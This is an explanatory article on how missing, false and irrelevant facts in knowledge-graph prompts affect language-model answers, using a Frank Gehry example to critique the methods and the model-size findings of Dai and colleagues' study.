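# Noisy and incomplete knowledge graphs in prompts: are larger language models more affected?

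## Knowledge graphs in prompts, and what can be wrong with them

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts in which named relations join entities such as people, buildings and cities. Each fact is a triple of the form (entity, relation, entity). The triple (Gehry Tower, architect, Frank Gehry) records that Frank Gehry designed the Gehry Tower, an office building in Hanover, Germany. One entity usually appears in many triples, so the facts form a network that a program can follow from a building to its architect and then to the architect's birthplace. The best-known open example is Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that anyone may edit. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, say it has over 120 million entities and call it the largest open knowledge graph on the web.

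Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can use a knowledge graph without retraining. A program looks up the triples relevant to a user's question and copies them into the prompt, the text the model receives as input. Correcting a triple is easy, whereas changing what a model has learned takes further training. Developers can also compare the model's answer with the triples in the prompt. But the graph's faults carry over into the prompt too, and how much harm they do may depend on the model's size.

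### From question to answer

The question "Where was the architect of the Gehry Tower born?" needs two facts. A prompt for it might contain these four triples:

- (Gehry Tower, architect, Frank Gehry)
- (Frank Gehry, place of birth, Toronto)
- (Gehry Tower, instance of, office building)
- (DZ Bank building, architect, Frank Gehry)

The tower's architect triple and the birthplace triple form the reasoning path, the chain that leads from the entity in the question to the answer, Toronto. The office-building triple and the DZ Bank triple are distractor facts, which are true but don't help answer the question. *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (Dai, Hua and colleagues, 2024) includes all of these triples except the birthplace triple in its sample prompts, which ask a simpler question about which business structures Gehry designed.

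A program has to find the triples first. It picks out the entities that the question mentions, here only the Gehry Tower, and matches each to its entry in the graph, a step called entity linking. It then expands from that entry to gather a subgraph, the part of the knowledge graph selected for one question. According to *LSP-RAG* (2026), the usual procedure is to expand this way and then copy the triples into the prompt. The architect triple is one step from the Gehry Tower, but the birthplace triple is attached to Frank Gehry, so the program must expand again from him. That second expansion also retrieves his other buildings, so a prompt about a tower in Hanover can include a bank in Berlin.

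Next the program turns the subgraph into text. The simplest form is a list like the one above, known as linearized triples; some systems write sentences instead. Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, put one triple on each line. An instruction above the list introduces the triples as facts "meaningful to answer the question", and the question follows the list. The instruction includes no warning that a triple could be wrong.

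Finally, the model generates its answer piece by piece. Without the graph, the probability of an answer *y* is P(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the question with its instruction. With the graph, the probability is P(*y* | *k*, *x*), where *k* is the text of the triples. Adding the graph changes the input but not the model.

Anything the model gets right without *k* comes from parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Baek and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was asked which member of the Black Eyed Peas appeared in the film *Poseidon*. Without triples in the prompt, it answered "Tariq Ali". With three triples, two listing members of the band and one naming a cast member of the film, it correctly answered "Fergie". Frank Gehry is famous enough that many models could probably answer "Toronto" without a graph. A correct answer therefore does not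 prove that the model used the triples, and any test with a damaged graph has to allow for answers that did not depend on the graph.

### Missing facts

Suppose the graph has no birthplace triple for Gehry. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026), a paper on answering questions from incomplete graphs, defines a graph as incomplete if it lacks one or more triples that a correct reasoning path requires. The prompt still names Gehry, so a model that learned his birthplace in training can complete the reasoning chain. *Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions* (2025) argues that the triples that remain in such a graph can even help, because they bring out related knowledge that the model already has.

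If the tower's architect triple is missing, "Toronto" is still the only city in the prompt, so a model could pick it without establishing who designed the tower. Losing the office-building triple should not affect the answer. The share of triples missing from a graph is therefore a poor guide to the harm done to any one question.

*Explore-over-Graph* attributes gaps in knowledge graphs to the size of real graphs, constant change in the world they describe, and the many relations that few entries record. In Wikidata, volunteers and import projects enter data independently of one another, and *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs* (2019) observed that this makes it very hard to measure what is still missing.

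Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, downloaded the Wikidata entries for 6,505,428 people on 6 August 2026 and found that 63.86% had no birthplace statement. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) cites a finding by Google that 71% of people in Freebase, an earlier graph, had no known place of birth. Because the two percentages come from different graphs, they don't show whether coverage has improved over time.

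Kronk's figure covers everyone in Wikidata, however obscure, but people ask mostly about the well known, whose entries are probably fuller, so it doesn't mean that a system would fail on two birthplace questions in three. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes real graphs as sparse, outdated and unevenly filled. The unevenness is plain in Kronk's data, where 80.28% of the people had a statement of sex or gender, 38.26% had a citizenship and 1.20% had an ethnic group. Statistical tests also ruled out that the gaps fall completely at random. Deleting triples at random in an experiment therefore imitates real incompleteness only roughly.

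Organisations that build a graph from their own documents often have a language model extract the entities and relations, and *Clue-RAG* (2025) reports that graphs made this way commonly miss important ones. A fact can also be in the graph but not reach the prompt. If entity linking fails, the program has no entity to expand from, and if a filter discards the birthplace triple, the model lacks that fact just as if Wikidata had never contained it.

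### False facts

Now suppose the graph contains (Frank Gehry, place of birth, Los Angeles). Gehry lived and worked there for most of his life, so an editor could easily make this mistake. The reasoning path is intact but leads to a wrong answer. A model that follows the prompt will answer "Los Angeles", even if the prompt contradicts what it learned in training.

Open editing allows such errors. Zhao and Takeda connect Wikidata's relatively loose editorial policy with errors in how it classifies entities, such as links that place an entity in too general a class. Facts also go out of date. For example, a triple about the location of a company's headquarters becomes false when the company moves, and stays false until someone updates it.

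DBpedia, a graph that software extracts from Wikipedia, has another kind of error, in which an entity is of the wrong type for its relation. Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026), in *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, used a type check to find the triple (Ibn al-Tilmidh, occupation, Baghdad), where the occupation should be a job or function but is a city. Of 5,830 triples about randomly chosen entities, 1,040 (about 18%) contradicted the expected types.

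Many of the rejected triples are true and fail only because DBpedia defines a relation too narrowly, so that 18% is not a rate of false facts. For example, DBpedia's relation for academic disciplines requires a journal as its first entity, so the triple linking Albert Einstein to physics fails the check. The method can also accept false triples. The one giving Los Angeles as Gehry's birthplace would pass because Los Angeles is a place.

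Measuring the true error rate means comparing triples with outside evidence, which is a huge task for Wikidata as a whole. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) cites a count of over a million Wikidata statements that lack a mandatory qualifier, a detail that the rules require alongside the fact. These statements are candidates for checking, but many may be true. Sampling has produced usable estimates for smaller or more uniform graphs. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* reports a manual evaluation that found YAGO, an older graph, to be 95% correct.

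Error rates vary most among graphs that a language model writes from its own parametric knowledge. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) presents a graph of 100 million triples drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In an automated check of 1,000 random triples, 75.5% were rated true and 19.5% false. In a manual check of 100, 14% were rated false. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports far fewer errors in a newer graph. Human judges rated 94.5% of 200 sampled triples true and 2.0% (only four triples) false.

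The chance of meeting a false triple grows with the length of the reasoning path. If 2% of triples are false and the errors are independent, both triples in the Gehry path are correct with probability 0.98², or about 96%. At the 19.5% rate from the automated GPTKB check, that probability falls to 0.805², or about 65%. These numbers are rough because real errors probably cluster, but they explain why a graph with a tolerable error rate per fact can cause trouble for questions that need several facts in a row.

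### Irrelevant facts

Distractor facts can appear in a prompt even when the graph contains no errors. The triple about the DZ Bank building is true and would answer a question about Gehry's work in Berlin. It becomes a defect only when the program selects it for a question about his birth.

Popular entities have many such triples. Baek and colleagues found 60 triples attached to *Poseidon* in Wikidata, such as its genre and publication date, and most were irrelevant to the question about the band. In WebQSP, a widely used set of test questions built on Freebase, 27% of the questions had more than 1,000 triples attached to their entities. To reduce the number, Baek and colleagues converted the question and each triple into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and kept only the triples closest to the question.

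Such a filter removes obviously irrelevant triples but may keep the more confusing ones. The DZ Bank triple shares the relation "architect" with the question, so it could easily rank above the birthplace triple, which mentions neither the tower nor architecture. A strict limit on the number of triples might then remove the birthplace triple, leaving the prompt without a fact needed to answer the question. A looser limit is more likely to keep that fact, but it also lets in more distractors.

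### Scale

The scale of a language model means its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. Makers of open models often put this number in the name. Vicuna 7B, for example, has about 7 billion parameters, and Vicuna 13B has about 13 billion. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network processes each piece of text, so the model has two counts, total parameters and active parameters. Anyone comparing such models by size has to specify which count they are using.

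Total parameters seem to matter more than active parameters for storing facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested many models on up to 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual recall and active parameters 41%. Across 93 models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. By Li's grading, a model with under half a billion parameters can name the capital of Norway, while giving the founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine, takes at least 235 billion. Larger models therefore usually have more parametric knowledge of their own when they are given a damaged graph.

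Many commercial developers do not publish parameter counts. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the model's size. Outsiders can estimate a model's size from its price and speed or, as Li does, from the amount of knowledge it contains, but the results are coarse. Li's estimates could be off by about a factor of three in either direction, so a model estimated at 300 billion parameters could plausibly have 100 billion or 900 billion. General ability is also an unreliable guide to size. Li cites a trend in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on reasoning tests. The strongest evidence about size comes from models of the same family and generation with published parameter counts.

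Dai and colleagues reported in 2024 that larger models lose more accuracy than smaller ones when the knowledge graph gets worse. The loss is measured from each model's own accuracy with the undamaged graph, so the model that loses more can still be the more accurate one. For example, a model that drops from 80% to 60% loses more points than one that drops from 50% to 40%, but it still answers more questions correctly. If the claim holds, a buyer with an unreliable graph may be paying for a large model whose advantage shrinks as the data get worse, and some of that money might be better spent on repairing the graph. If it does not hold, choosing a smaller model for robustness gives up accuracy without making the results more robust.

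## How to damage a graph for a test

Real graphs seldom come with a list of their errors and gaps, so researchers create these faults themselves to test how they affect a model. They start with a subgraph that contains the answer, damage it and ask the same question again. Two tests with the same reported damage, such as 30%, can leave very different facts in the prompt.

### Random deletion

To imitate an incomplete graph, Dai and colleagues delete a share of the subgraph's entities at random, from 10% up to 90%. A triple needs both of its entities, so deleting one should also remove every triple that contains it. The Gehry Tower prompt has four triples and five entities. Without Toronto, it loses only the birthplace triple. Without Frank Gehry, all that remains is:

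- (Gehry Tower, instance of, office building)

Both cases count as 20% damage, one entity in five, but the first removes one triple and the second removes three.

Real gaps are usually narrower than this. Kronk's count of missing birthplaces covered people who have an entry in Wikidata, often with other facts. Deleting single triples imitates such gaps better, because it can remove Gehry's birthplace and leave his buildings in the graph. Deleting a whole entity is closer to a missing entry or a failure of entity linking.

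### Random replacement

To imitate false facts, Dai and colleagues swap entities for unrelated ones drawn at random from the knowledge graph. If Lake Victoria takes the place of Toronto, the prompt gives a lake in Africa as Gehry's birthplace, and the correct answer is gone. If Lake Victoria takes the place of Frank Gehry throughout, the prompt becomes:

- (Gehry Tower, architect, Lake Victoria)
- (Lake Victoria, place of birth, Toronto)
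- (Gehry Tower, instance of, office building)
- (DZ Bank building, architect, Lake Victoria)

Three of the four triples are now false, but the chain still leads from the tower to Toronto, so a model that follows it mechanically will answer correctly. Deleting Gehry would have broken the chain, so replacement doesn't always do more damage than deletion for a given question.

Errors from random replacement are more like the DBpedia triple that gives a man's occupation as Baghdad than the false claim that Gehry was born in Los Angeles. A model can tell that a lake is not an architect without knowing anything about Gehry, but it needs to know where he was born to reject Los Angeles. Tests that use random replacement therefore provide little evidence about how models handle plausible errors.

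At high replacement levels, a prompt may contain few false facts about the question's subject. *Counter-intuitive* (Dai, Hua and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, includes a prompt with 90% replacement for a question about the island country that uses the pound sterling. None of the prompt's 16 triples mentions the United Kingdom or the pound. Most are true statements about places in the Dutch province of South Holland, and three list a village as containing itself. Random swaps of single entities do not explain why so many of the triples are true. A model given this prompt receives mostly irrelevant facts, although the test counts them as false.

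### Removal of the whole reasoning path

The first version also includes a test that removes all reasoning paths and keeps the rest of the subgraph. Dai and colleagues describe this as deleting every entity on the path. In the Gehry example, those entities are the tower, Gehry and Toronto. Deleting them would empty the four-triple prompt, since each triple contains either the tower or Gehry. In a larger subgraph, only triples containing none of these entities would remain, such as (DZ Bank building, location, Berlin).

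Their sample prompts don't fit that description. One question asks for the occupation that belongs to manga, and the correct answer is "mangaka", a manga artist. After the removal, two triples in the prompt still give "mangaka" as someone's occupation. It looks as if the procedure removed the triples on the path and left its entities wherever else they occurred. Applied in this way to the Gehry prompt, it leaves two triples:

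- (Gehry Tower, instance of, office building)
- (DZ Bank building, architect, Frank Gehry)

Toronto no longer appears in this subgraph, but it would if the subgraph also contained (Art Gallery of Ontario, location, Toronto). A model could then choose Toronto as Gehry's likely birthplace without any evidence that he was born there.

Path removal simulates a search that finds the right part of the graph but misses the facts that matter. It does not simulate the more common case in which only one link is missing.

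### Addition of neighbouring facts

For irrelevant facts, Dai and colleagues begin with the reasoning path alone and add random neighbours. One setting fixes how many neighbours each entity gains, and another fixes whether the expansion runs for one step or two. With one neighbour each and one step, the Gehry path could grow to:

- (Gehry Tower, architect, Frank Gehry)
- (Frank Gehry, place of birth, Toronto)
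- (Gehry Tower, instance of, office building)
- (DZ Bank building, architect, Frank Gehry)
- (Toronto, country, Canada)

Three of the six entities are now additions. The mildest expansion keeps each new neighbour with 50% probability. In the largest, every path entity gains two neighbours and each of those gains two more, so six of every seven entities lie off the path. Two of the middle settings add the same number of entities. One adds two neighbours a single step away, and the other adds one neighbour at each of two steps, so comparing them separates the effect of distance from that of quantity.

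Adding random neighbouring facts imitates a program that retrieves too much, although a real filter does not choose neighbours at random. A randomly added fact may also help the model instead of distracting it. For instance, Gehry's Canadian citizenship would make Toronto a better guess.

The deletion and replacement tests start from this same largest expansion. Their undamaged subgraph is therefore mostly facts off the reasoning path, so much of the random damage falls on triples that aren't needed to answer the question.

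### What the percentage means

If a test damages each entity independently with probability *p*, a triple keeps both its entities with probability (1 − *p*)², exactly one with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and neither with probability *p*². The two-step Gehry path contains three entities, so it stays intact with probability (1 − *p*)³.

| Share of entities damaged | Triples with both entities intact | Triples with one entity damaged | Triples with both damaged | Chance that the two-step path is intact |
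|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 73% |
| 30% | 49% | 42% | 9% | 34% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 70% | 9% | 42% | 49% | 3% |
| 90% | 1% | 18% | 81% | 0.1% |

A test labelled 30% thus damages about half of the triples, and one labelled 90% leaves about one in a hundred intact. When entities are replaced, raising the percentage also changes the kind of damage. A triple with one entity swapped is usually a false statement about something in the original subgraph, while a triple with both swapped has lost its connection to the question. Triples with one swap are most common at 50% and become rarer after that, so moving from 50% to 90% mainly makes the prompt less relevant.

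These figures are approximate. A test that deletes a fixed number of entities gives slightly different ones. For example, if one of the five Gehry entities is deleted, a given triple survives with probability 60%, while the formula gives 64%. A larger uncertainty is whether Dai and colleagues counted entities or triples. They define the damage by nodes, meaning entities, but elsewhere in the first version they write of deleting up to 90% of the triples. If the percentage refers to triples, the two-step path would survive with probability 49% at 30% damage and 1% at 90% damage.

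Vicuna 7B's results favour the second reading, though they don't prove it. Under the largest expansion, a path of three entities grows to 21 entities joined by about 20 triples, if no neighbours are shared. Deleting 90% of the entities would leave 0.2 triples on average, so most prompts would contain none. Yet Vicuna 7B, the smallest model in the study, still scored well above its closed-book level at 90% deletion, which is easier to explain if a few triples remained.

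### Choosing which triples to delete

Random deletion mixes questions that lost a vital fact with questions that lost nothing important. In MissDiag, Wang and colleagues separate the two by choosing triples according to their position in the subgraph. They first set a removal budget. For a subgraph of *n* triples and a severity *α* between 0 and 1, the number to remove is

*k* = min(*n* − 1, max(1, round(*αn*))).

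The budget is zero if *α* is zero or the subgraph has only one triple. Otherwise the formula removes at least one triple and always keeps at least one. With *n* = 10 and *α* = 0.3, *αn* is 3, so it removes three triples. A subgraph of two triples loses one at every severity above zero, so a nominal severity of 10% removes half of its triples.

Four rules, which Wang and colleagues call operators, determine which triples to remove. Two of them use distances, counted in steps along the graph, ignoring direction. Source depth is the distance from the question's entity to the farther end of a triple, and answer distance is the distance from the answer to the nearer end. The table shows three of the rules applied to a Gehry subgraph of ten triples, with the Gehry Tower as the question's entity, Toronto as the answer and a budget of three.

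| Triple | Source depth | Answer distance | Rules that remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Gehry Tower, architect, Frank Gehry) | 1 | 1 | source-context, relation-level, possibly answer-adjacent |
| (Frank Gehry, place of birth, Toronto) | 2 | 0 | answer-adjacent |
| (Gehry Tower, instance of, office building) | 1 | 2 | source-context |
| (DZ Bank building, architect, Frank Gehry) | 2 | 1 | relation-level, possibly answer-adjacent |
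| (Dancing House, architect, Frank Gehry) | 2 | 1 | relation-level, possibly answer-adjacent |
| (Gehry Tower, location, Hanover) | 1 | 2 | source-context |
| (DZ Bank building, location, Berlin) | 3 | 2 | none |
| (Toronto, country, Canada) | 3 | 0 | answer-adjacent |
| (Hanover, country, Germany) | 2 | 3 | none |
| (Canada, capital, Ottawa) | 4 | 1 | possibly answer-adjacent |

**Random removal** takes any three triples. Both path triples survive in 56 of the 120 possible draws, or about 47%.

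**Source-context removal** removes triples that touch the question's entity but not the answer, starting with the lowest source depth. The example has three such triples, including the architect triple. The word "context" is therefore misleading for a question with several steps, because the first link of its reasoning path also fits the definition. The ordering has little effect because every candidate touches the question's entity, so its depth can't exceed 1, and a fixed tie-breaking rule usually decides which triple is removed first. This method imitates a thin entry for the entity that the user asks about.

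**Relation-level removal** groups the triples by relation and removes whole groups, starting with the most frequent. Here it removes all three architect triples and keeps the birthplace triple. Real graphs, by contrast, tend to have gaps in the rarer relations.

**Answer-adjacent removal** selects from the triples that touch the answer or lie one step from it, starting with the nearest. It deletes the birthplace triple and the Canada triple, then one of the four triples at distance 1. Toronto no longer appears in the prompt, because Wang and colleagues leave out entities that have lost all their triples. The model has to supply the name from parametric knowledge. This is a worst case for a missing fact, and users would encounter it whenever the graph doesn't contain the answer.

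The budget is a maximum, since a rule can run out of candidates. At *α* = 0.5, it allows five removals from the ten triples, but source-context removal still has only three candidates. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues saw little extra harm from that rule as severity rose. If a rule has no candidates for a question, they leave the question out of that rule's average. Their main comparison uses 1,050 questions to which all four rules apply. Every system receives the same damaged subgraph for a given question and rule, so a difference between two models cannot come from different deletions.

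### Altered relations and plausible errors

MissDiag only deletes. Sui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, combine deletion with three ways of making triples false, and set the level by the percentage of triples affected. They work on subgraphs of DBpedia and use questions that call for a paragraph in reply. Their four procedures act on the Gehry example as follows:

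- Relation swapping exchanges the relations of two triples. The path becomes (Gehry Tower, place of birth, Frank Gehry) and (Frank Gehry, architect, Toronto). Swapping the two architect triples would change nothing.
- Relation replacement gives one triple a different relation, such as (Frank Gehry, place of death, Toronto).
- Edge rewiring gives one triple a different second entity, such as (Frank Gehry, place of birth, Hanover), and leaves Gehry's other triples alone.
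- Edge deletion removes one triple.

The first two procedures leave Toronto in the prompt, so a model may still find the answer by ignoring the relations. Dai and colleagues' replacement test never changes a relation, so it cannot imitate a graph that has the right entities but the wrong link between them.

Sui and colleagues describe relation replacement as a source of "harder negatives", false triples that are close in meaning to the true ones. Their formula seems to do the opposite, because it picks the relation with the lowest score under a function adapted from a measure of how likely a triple is to belong to the original graph. The lowest-scoring relation should be the least plausible one, giving something like (Frank Gehry, capital, Toronto). Their measurements support this reading, since relation replacement changed the meaning of the graph far more than the other procedures did.

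Edge rewiring produces the errors most like ordinary factual ones, but it rules out a kind of mistake that people make. The new entity must not be a direct neighbour of the first one, so if the graph records that Gehry lived in Los Angeles, rewiring can never make Los Angeles his birthplace.

*KG-FPQ* (2024), a set of false-premise questions made from a subset of Wikidata, offers a finer scale of plausibility. Its six editing methods vary how far the new entity is from the triple's first entity in the graph, and how closely it is associated with the entity it replaces. In a triple linking Gehry to Toronto, Los Angeles would be a replacement near Gehry and of the same kind as Toronto. Nairobi would be of the same kind but probably far from Gehry in the graph, and "office building" would be near him but of the wrong kind. *KG-FPQ* uses the false triples to write questions, but the same grading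 could produce damaged prompts that range from absurd to believable.

Sui and colleagues also measure how much each procedure changes the graph. One measure uses a language model to estimate whether each remaining triple belongs to the original, and two others compare the pattern of connections. The first measure barely changes under deletion until every triple is gone, because the remaining triples are still true, so it doesn't show when the one necessary fact is missing. It doesn't predict the loss of accuracy either. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020), from which Sui and colleagues adapted their procedures, some models kept high accuracy even after extensive corruption of the graph's meaning and structure.

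The timing of the damage matters too. Dai and colleagues damage the facts that go into the prompt, whereas Sui and colleagues damage the graph before a program selects facts from it. The program may leave out a triple with an absurd relation because it no longer resembles the question. The prompt then lacks a fact instead of containing a false one, so the percentage of false triples in the prompt can differ from the percentage in the graph.

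### Deleting only what other facts support

In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) criticize tests that delete triples at random or along the shortest path from question to answer. Such deletions can remove the only evidence for an answer, in which case a wrong reply does not show that the model reasons badly. Their criticism covers an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* (2025).

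Their alternative deletes a triple only if other triples support it. A program first searches the graph for rules, such as the rule that a person's brother is another child of the same parent. For each rule, it selects up to 30 cases in which the graph contains both the conditions and the conclusion. It then deletes the conclusion and keeps the conditions, never deleting a triple that another selected case needs. GPT-4 writes a question about each deleted fact.

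In the four-triple Gehry prompt, nothing else supports the birthplace, so this procedure would leave that triple alone. Suppose the graph also listed a sibling of Gehry who was born in Toronto, and the program had found the rule that siblings share a birthplace. It could then delete Gehry's own birthplace triple, and the prompt might contain:

- (Gehry Tower, architect, Frank Gehry)
- (Frank Gehry, sibling, the sibling)
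- (the sibling, place of birth, Toronto)

The answer is now a reasonable inference but not a certain one, because siblings can be born in different cities. Zhou and colleagues accept a rule if its conclusion appears in the graph in at least 30% of the cases that meet its conditions. In some of the other cases, the conclusion may be true but unrecorded, but a threshold that low also admits rules that often fail. One of their examples infers that a Nokia phone belongs to a product series because its successor does. They report checking that the questions remain answerable, yet a cautious model could still decline to draw such a conclusion. The procedure imitates redundant graphs, in which a missing fact can be inferred from the facts around it, and excludes the many real gaps where no such inference is possible.

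The percentage of triples deleted from a whole graph can be a poor measure of how much the deletion affects the test questions. Zhou and colleagues delete 32,101 of about 20.5 million triples from their version of Wikidata, or 0.16%, but every question loses the triple that directly states one of its answers. The same method removes about 10% of the triples in their smallest graph, which records family relationships.

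By default, Zhou and colleagues also replace the names of entities with random numbers. Frank Gehry might become 7 and Toronto 39, so a model can no longer recall where 7 was born. This isolates reasoning over the graph from parametric knowledge. Larger models usually have more of that knowledge, so a comparison of sizes without it may not carry over to prompts with ordinary names.

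## The experiment behind the claim that larger models degrade more

The damage test was one of several experiments in a study mainly about prompt formats. Dai and colleagues gave three language models the same questions with increasingly damaged subgraphs and recorded how far accuracy fell. They did not train the models further.

### Models, questions and prompts

The three models, all from 2023, are Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B and ChatGPT. The two Vicuna models are open chat models built on Meta's LLaMA models, and they differ mainly in size. It is reasonable to assume that ChatGPT is the largest of the three, but outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not published its size.

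The questions come from three public datasets that pair each question with a formal query for retrieving its answer from Wikidata. Dai and colleagues kept 64 of the 265 questions in QALD-7, discarding those that had wrong answers, needed only one step or had reasoning paths that did not fit their expansion rules. They also drew 2,000 questions at random from each of the other two sets, LC-QuAD 2.0 (about 30,000 questions) and KQAPro (about 104,000), because putting every question to ChatGPT would have taken too long.

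The formal query also supplies the reasoning path. One question asks which island country uses the pound sterling. Running its query fills in the missing entity and gives two triples:

- (pound sterling, country, United Kingdom)
- (United Kingdom, instance of, island country)

A program then added neighbouring facts up to the largest expansion, damaged the expanded graph and listed its triples in no particular order. The prompt therefore always contained the path to the answer before any damage, whereas a real search might miss it.

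An instruction and a few worked examples preceded the triples in the prompt. The model was told to give only the answer, such as a list of entities, or a number for counting questions, and to reply "None" if a question was unanswerable.

### The scores

The table gives scores in per cent. "No graph" is the closed-book score.

| Questions | Model | Undamaged | 30% replaced | 90% replaced | 90% deleted | No graph |
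|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-7 | ChatGPT | 82.56 | 79.90 | 54.30 | 62.42 | 71.45 |
| QALD-7 | Vicuna 13B | 77.00 | 78.70 | 56.23 | 57.51 | 60.82 |
| QALD-7 | Vicuna 7B | 65.70 | 59.08 | 45.02 | 46.64 | 14.35 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | ChatGPT | 50.60 | 43.60 | 17.64 | 19.16 | 16.42 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | Vicuna 13B | 42.98 | 38.85 | 17.51 | 18.48 | 13.47 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | Vicuna 7B | 32.84 | 28.10 | 11.98 | 13.21 | 2.60 |
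| KQAPro | ChatGPT | 54.03 | 46.87 | 19.77 | 19.91 | 15.77 |
| KQAPro | Vicuna 13B | 32.75 | 29.81 | 14.90 | 14.15 | 10.29 |
| KQAPro | Vicuna 7B | 27.63 | 24.58 | 9.82 | 10.49 | 3.55 |

Dai and colleagues conclude from these results that replacing entities hurts more than deleting them and that larger models lose more accuracy than smaller ones.

### Replacement against deletion

At 90% damage, replacement gives a lower score than deletion in every row except Vicuna 13B on KQAPro, or eight of the nine. The differences are small except for ChatGPT on QALD-7, which scores 8 points lower with replacement. No other gap in the table exceeds 1.7 points.

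The milder levels of damage weaken the finding further. Across all nine levels, from 10% to 90%, replacement gives a lower score than deletion in 52 of 81 comparisons, a higher score in 25 and the same score in four. On KQAPro, deletion gave the lower score slightly more often than replacement did. False facts may well be worse than missing ones, but this test is weak evidence for that, perhaps because random swaps produce so many triples that are merely irrelevant.

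### Size

The published losses, each the undamaged score minus the score at 90% damage, rise with model size on all three question sets and for both kinds of damage. With replacement on LC-QuAD 2.0, for example, Vicuna 7B lost 20.86 points, Vicuna 13B lost 25.47 and ChatGPT lost 32.96.

ChatGPT accounts for most of the pattern. The two Vicuna models' losses differ by almost 5 points on LC-QuAD 2.0 for both kinds of damage, by 1.5 points for deletion on KQAPro, and by less than half a point in the other three comparisons. With 2,000 questions, a gap of 5 points is probably more than chance, but the smaller gaps could easily be due to which questions and entities the program happened to draw.

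Which of the two Vicunas loses more also depends on the level of damage. At 30% replacement, the smaller one lost more on all three question sets, but two of those differences are tiny, and the third comes from QALD-7, where Vicuna 13B's score rose slightly. ChatGPT still lost the most on the two large sets, about 7 points on each.

Dai and colleagues describe "an inverse proportionality between a model's robustness and its size", but the data show at most that larger models rank as less robust. Under inverse proportionality, doubling a model's size would halve its robustness. Vicuna 13B has nearly twice as many parameters as Vicuna 7B, yet its losses are about a quarter larger on LC-QuAD 2.0 and less than a tenth larger elsewhere.

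Vicuna 13B lost more than Vicuna 7B but still outscored it at every level of damage, on every question set, for both deletion and replacement. But ChatGPT's lead over Vicuna 13B shrank on LC-QuAD 2.0 from 7.6 points with an undamaged graph to 0.1 at 90% replacement, and on QALD-7 ChatGPT ended 2 points behind. Since the models' scores converge as the graph is destroyed, the model that starts highest has the most points to lose, and other ways of measuring the loss can rank the models differently.

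### An error in how the table defines the loss

The caption of the corruption table defines the loss as the gap between a model's best and worst scores, but the figures in the table are the undamaged score minus the score at 90% corruption. The two agree only if a model does best with an undamaged graph, and on QALD-7 the Vicuna models sometimes did better with a damaged one. Vicuna 7B scored 65.70 with the full subgraph and 70.00 with 20% of it deleted.

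Under the caption's definition, Vicuna 7B's loss for deletion on QALD-7 would be 23.4 points instead of 19.1, so the smallest model would lose the most, ahead of ChatGPT at 20.1. The undamaged score is the more sensible starting point, because the best of ten scores will often be a lucky one. But since the choice of definition can move the smallest model from the smallest loss to the largest, the QALD-7 results are weak evidence about the effect of model size.

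Other QALD-7 scores are just as erratic. Vicuna 7B scored higher at 50% deletion (66.86) than at 40% (55.27). With 64 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 5 points, so such swings are expected. In the first version, Dai and colleagues warn that the small number of simple questions in this set could bias the results.

### What counted as a wrong answer

In the first version, an answer is correct if its text is similar enough to the reference answer. A standard function in the Python programming language computes the similarity as

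2*M* / *T*,

where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the total number of characters in the two texts. Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 0.7, which they chose by rechecking a sample of answers. If the reference is "1187" and a model answers "1186", three characters match out of eight in total, so the similarity is 0.75 and the wrong year counts as correct. If the reference is "Toronto" and the model answers "Toronto, Canada", the similarity is 0.64 and a right answer counts as wrong.

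The final version describes exact matching instead, which would reject the wrong year. It might also reject "nonfiction", which ChatGPT gave in one published example where the reference was "Non-fiction", unless the program ignored hyphens and capitals. A different rule should change at least a few results among thousands of answers, yet every score in the corruption table is the same in both versions. Either the scores still come from the old rule or one of the descriptions is inaccurate.

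The first version defines the score as the share of questions answered correctly, but some scores don't match a whole number of correct answers. A score of 82.56% on 64 questions would mean 52.8 correct answers, and 54.03% on 2,000 would mean 1,080.6. The program may have given partial credit when a question had several correct answers, but anyone trying to reproduce the scores would have to guess how they were calculated.

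The instruction to answer "None" when the model can't find an answer matters more for the comparison of sizes. ChatGPT answered "United Kingdom" when asked without a graph which island country uses the pound sterling. It answered "None" when given a subgraph at 90% replacement that did not mention the pound. That reply is reasonable under the instruction, but it lowers the score as much as a false answer would. In another published example, the graph misled ChatGPT. It correctly named the opposite of fiction without a graph, but answered "historical fiction" when given triples mostly about Irish politicians, including one that listed a work's genre as historical fiction.

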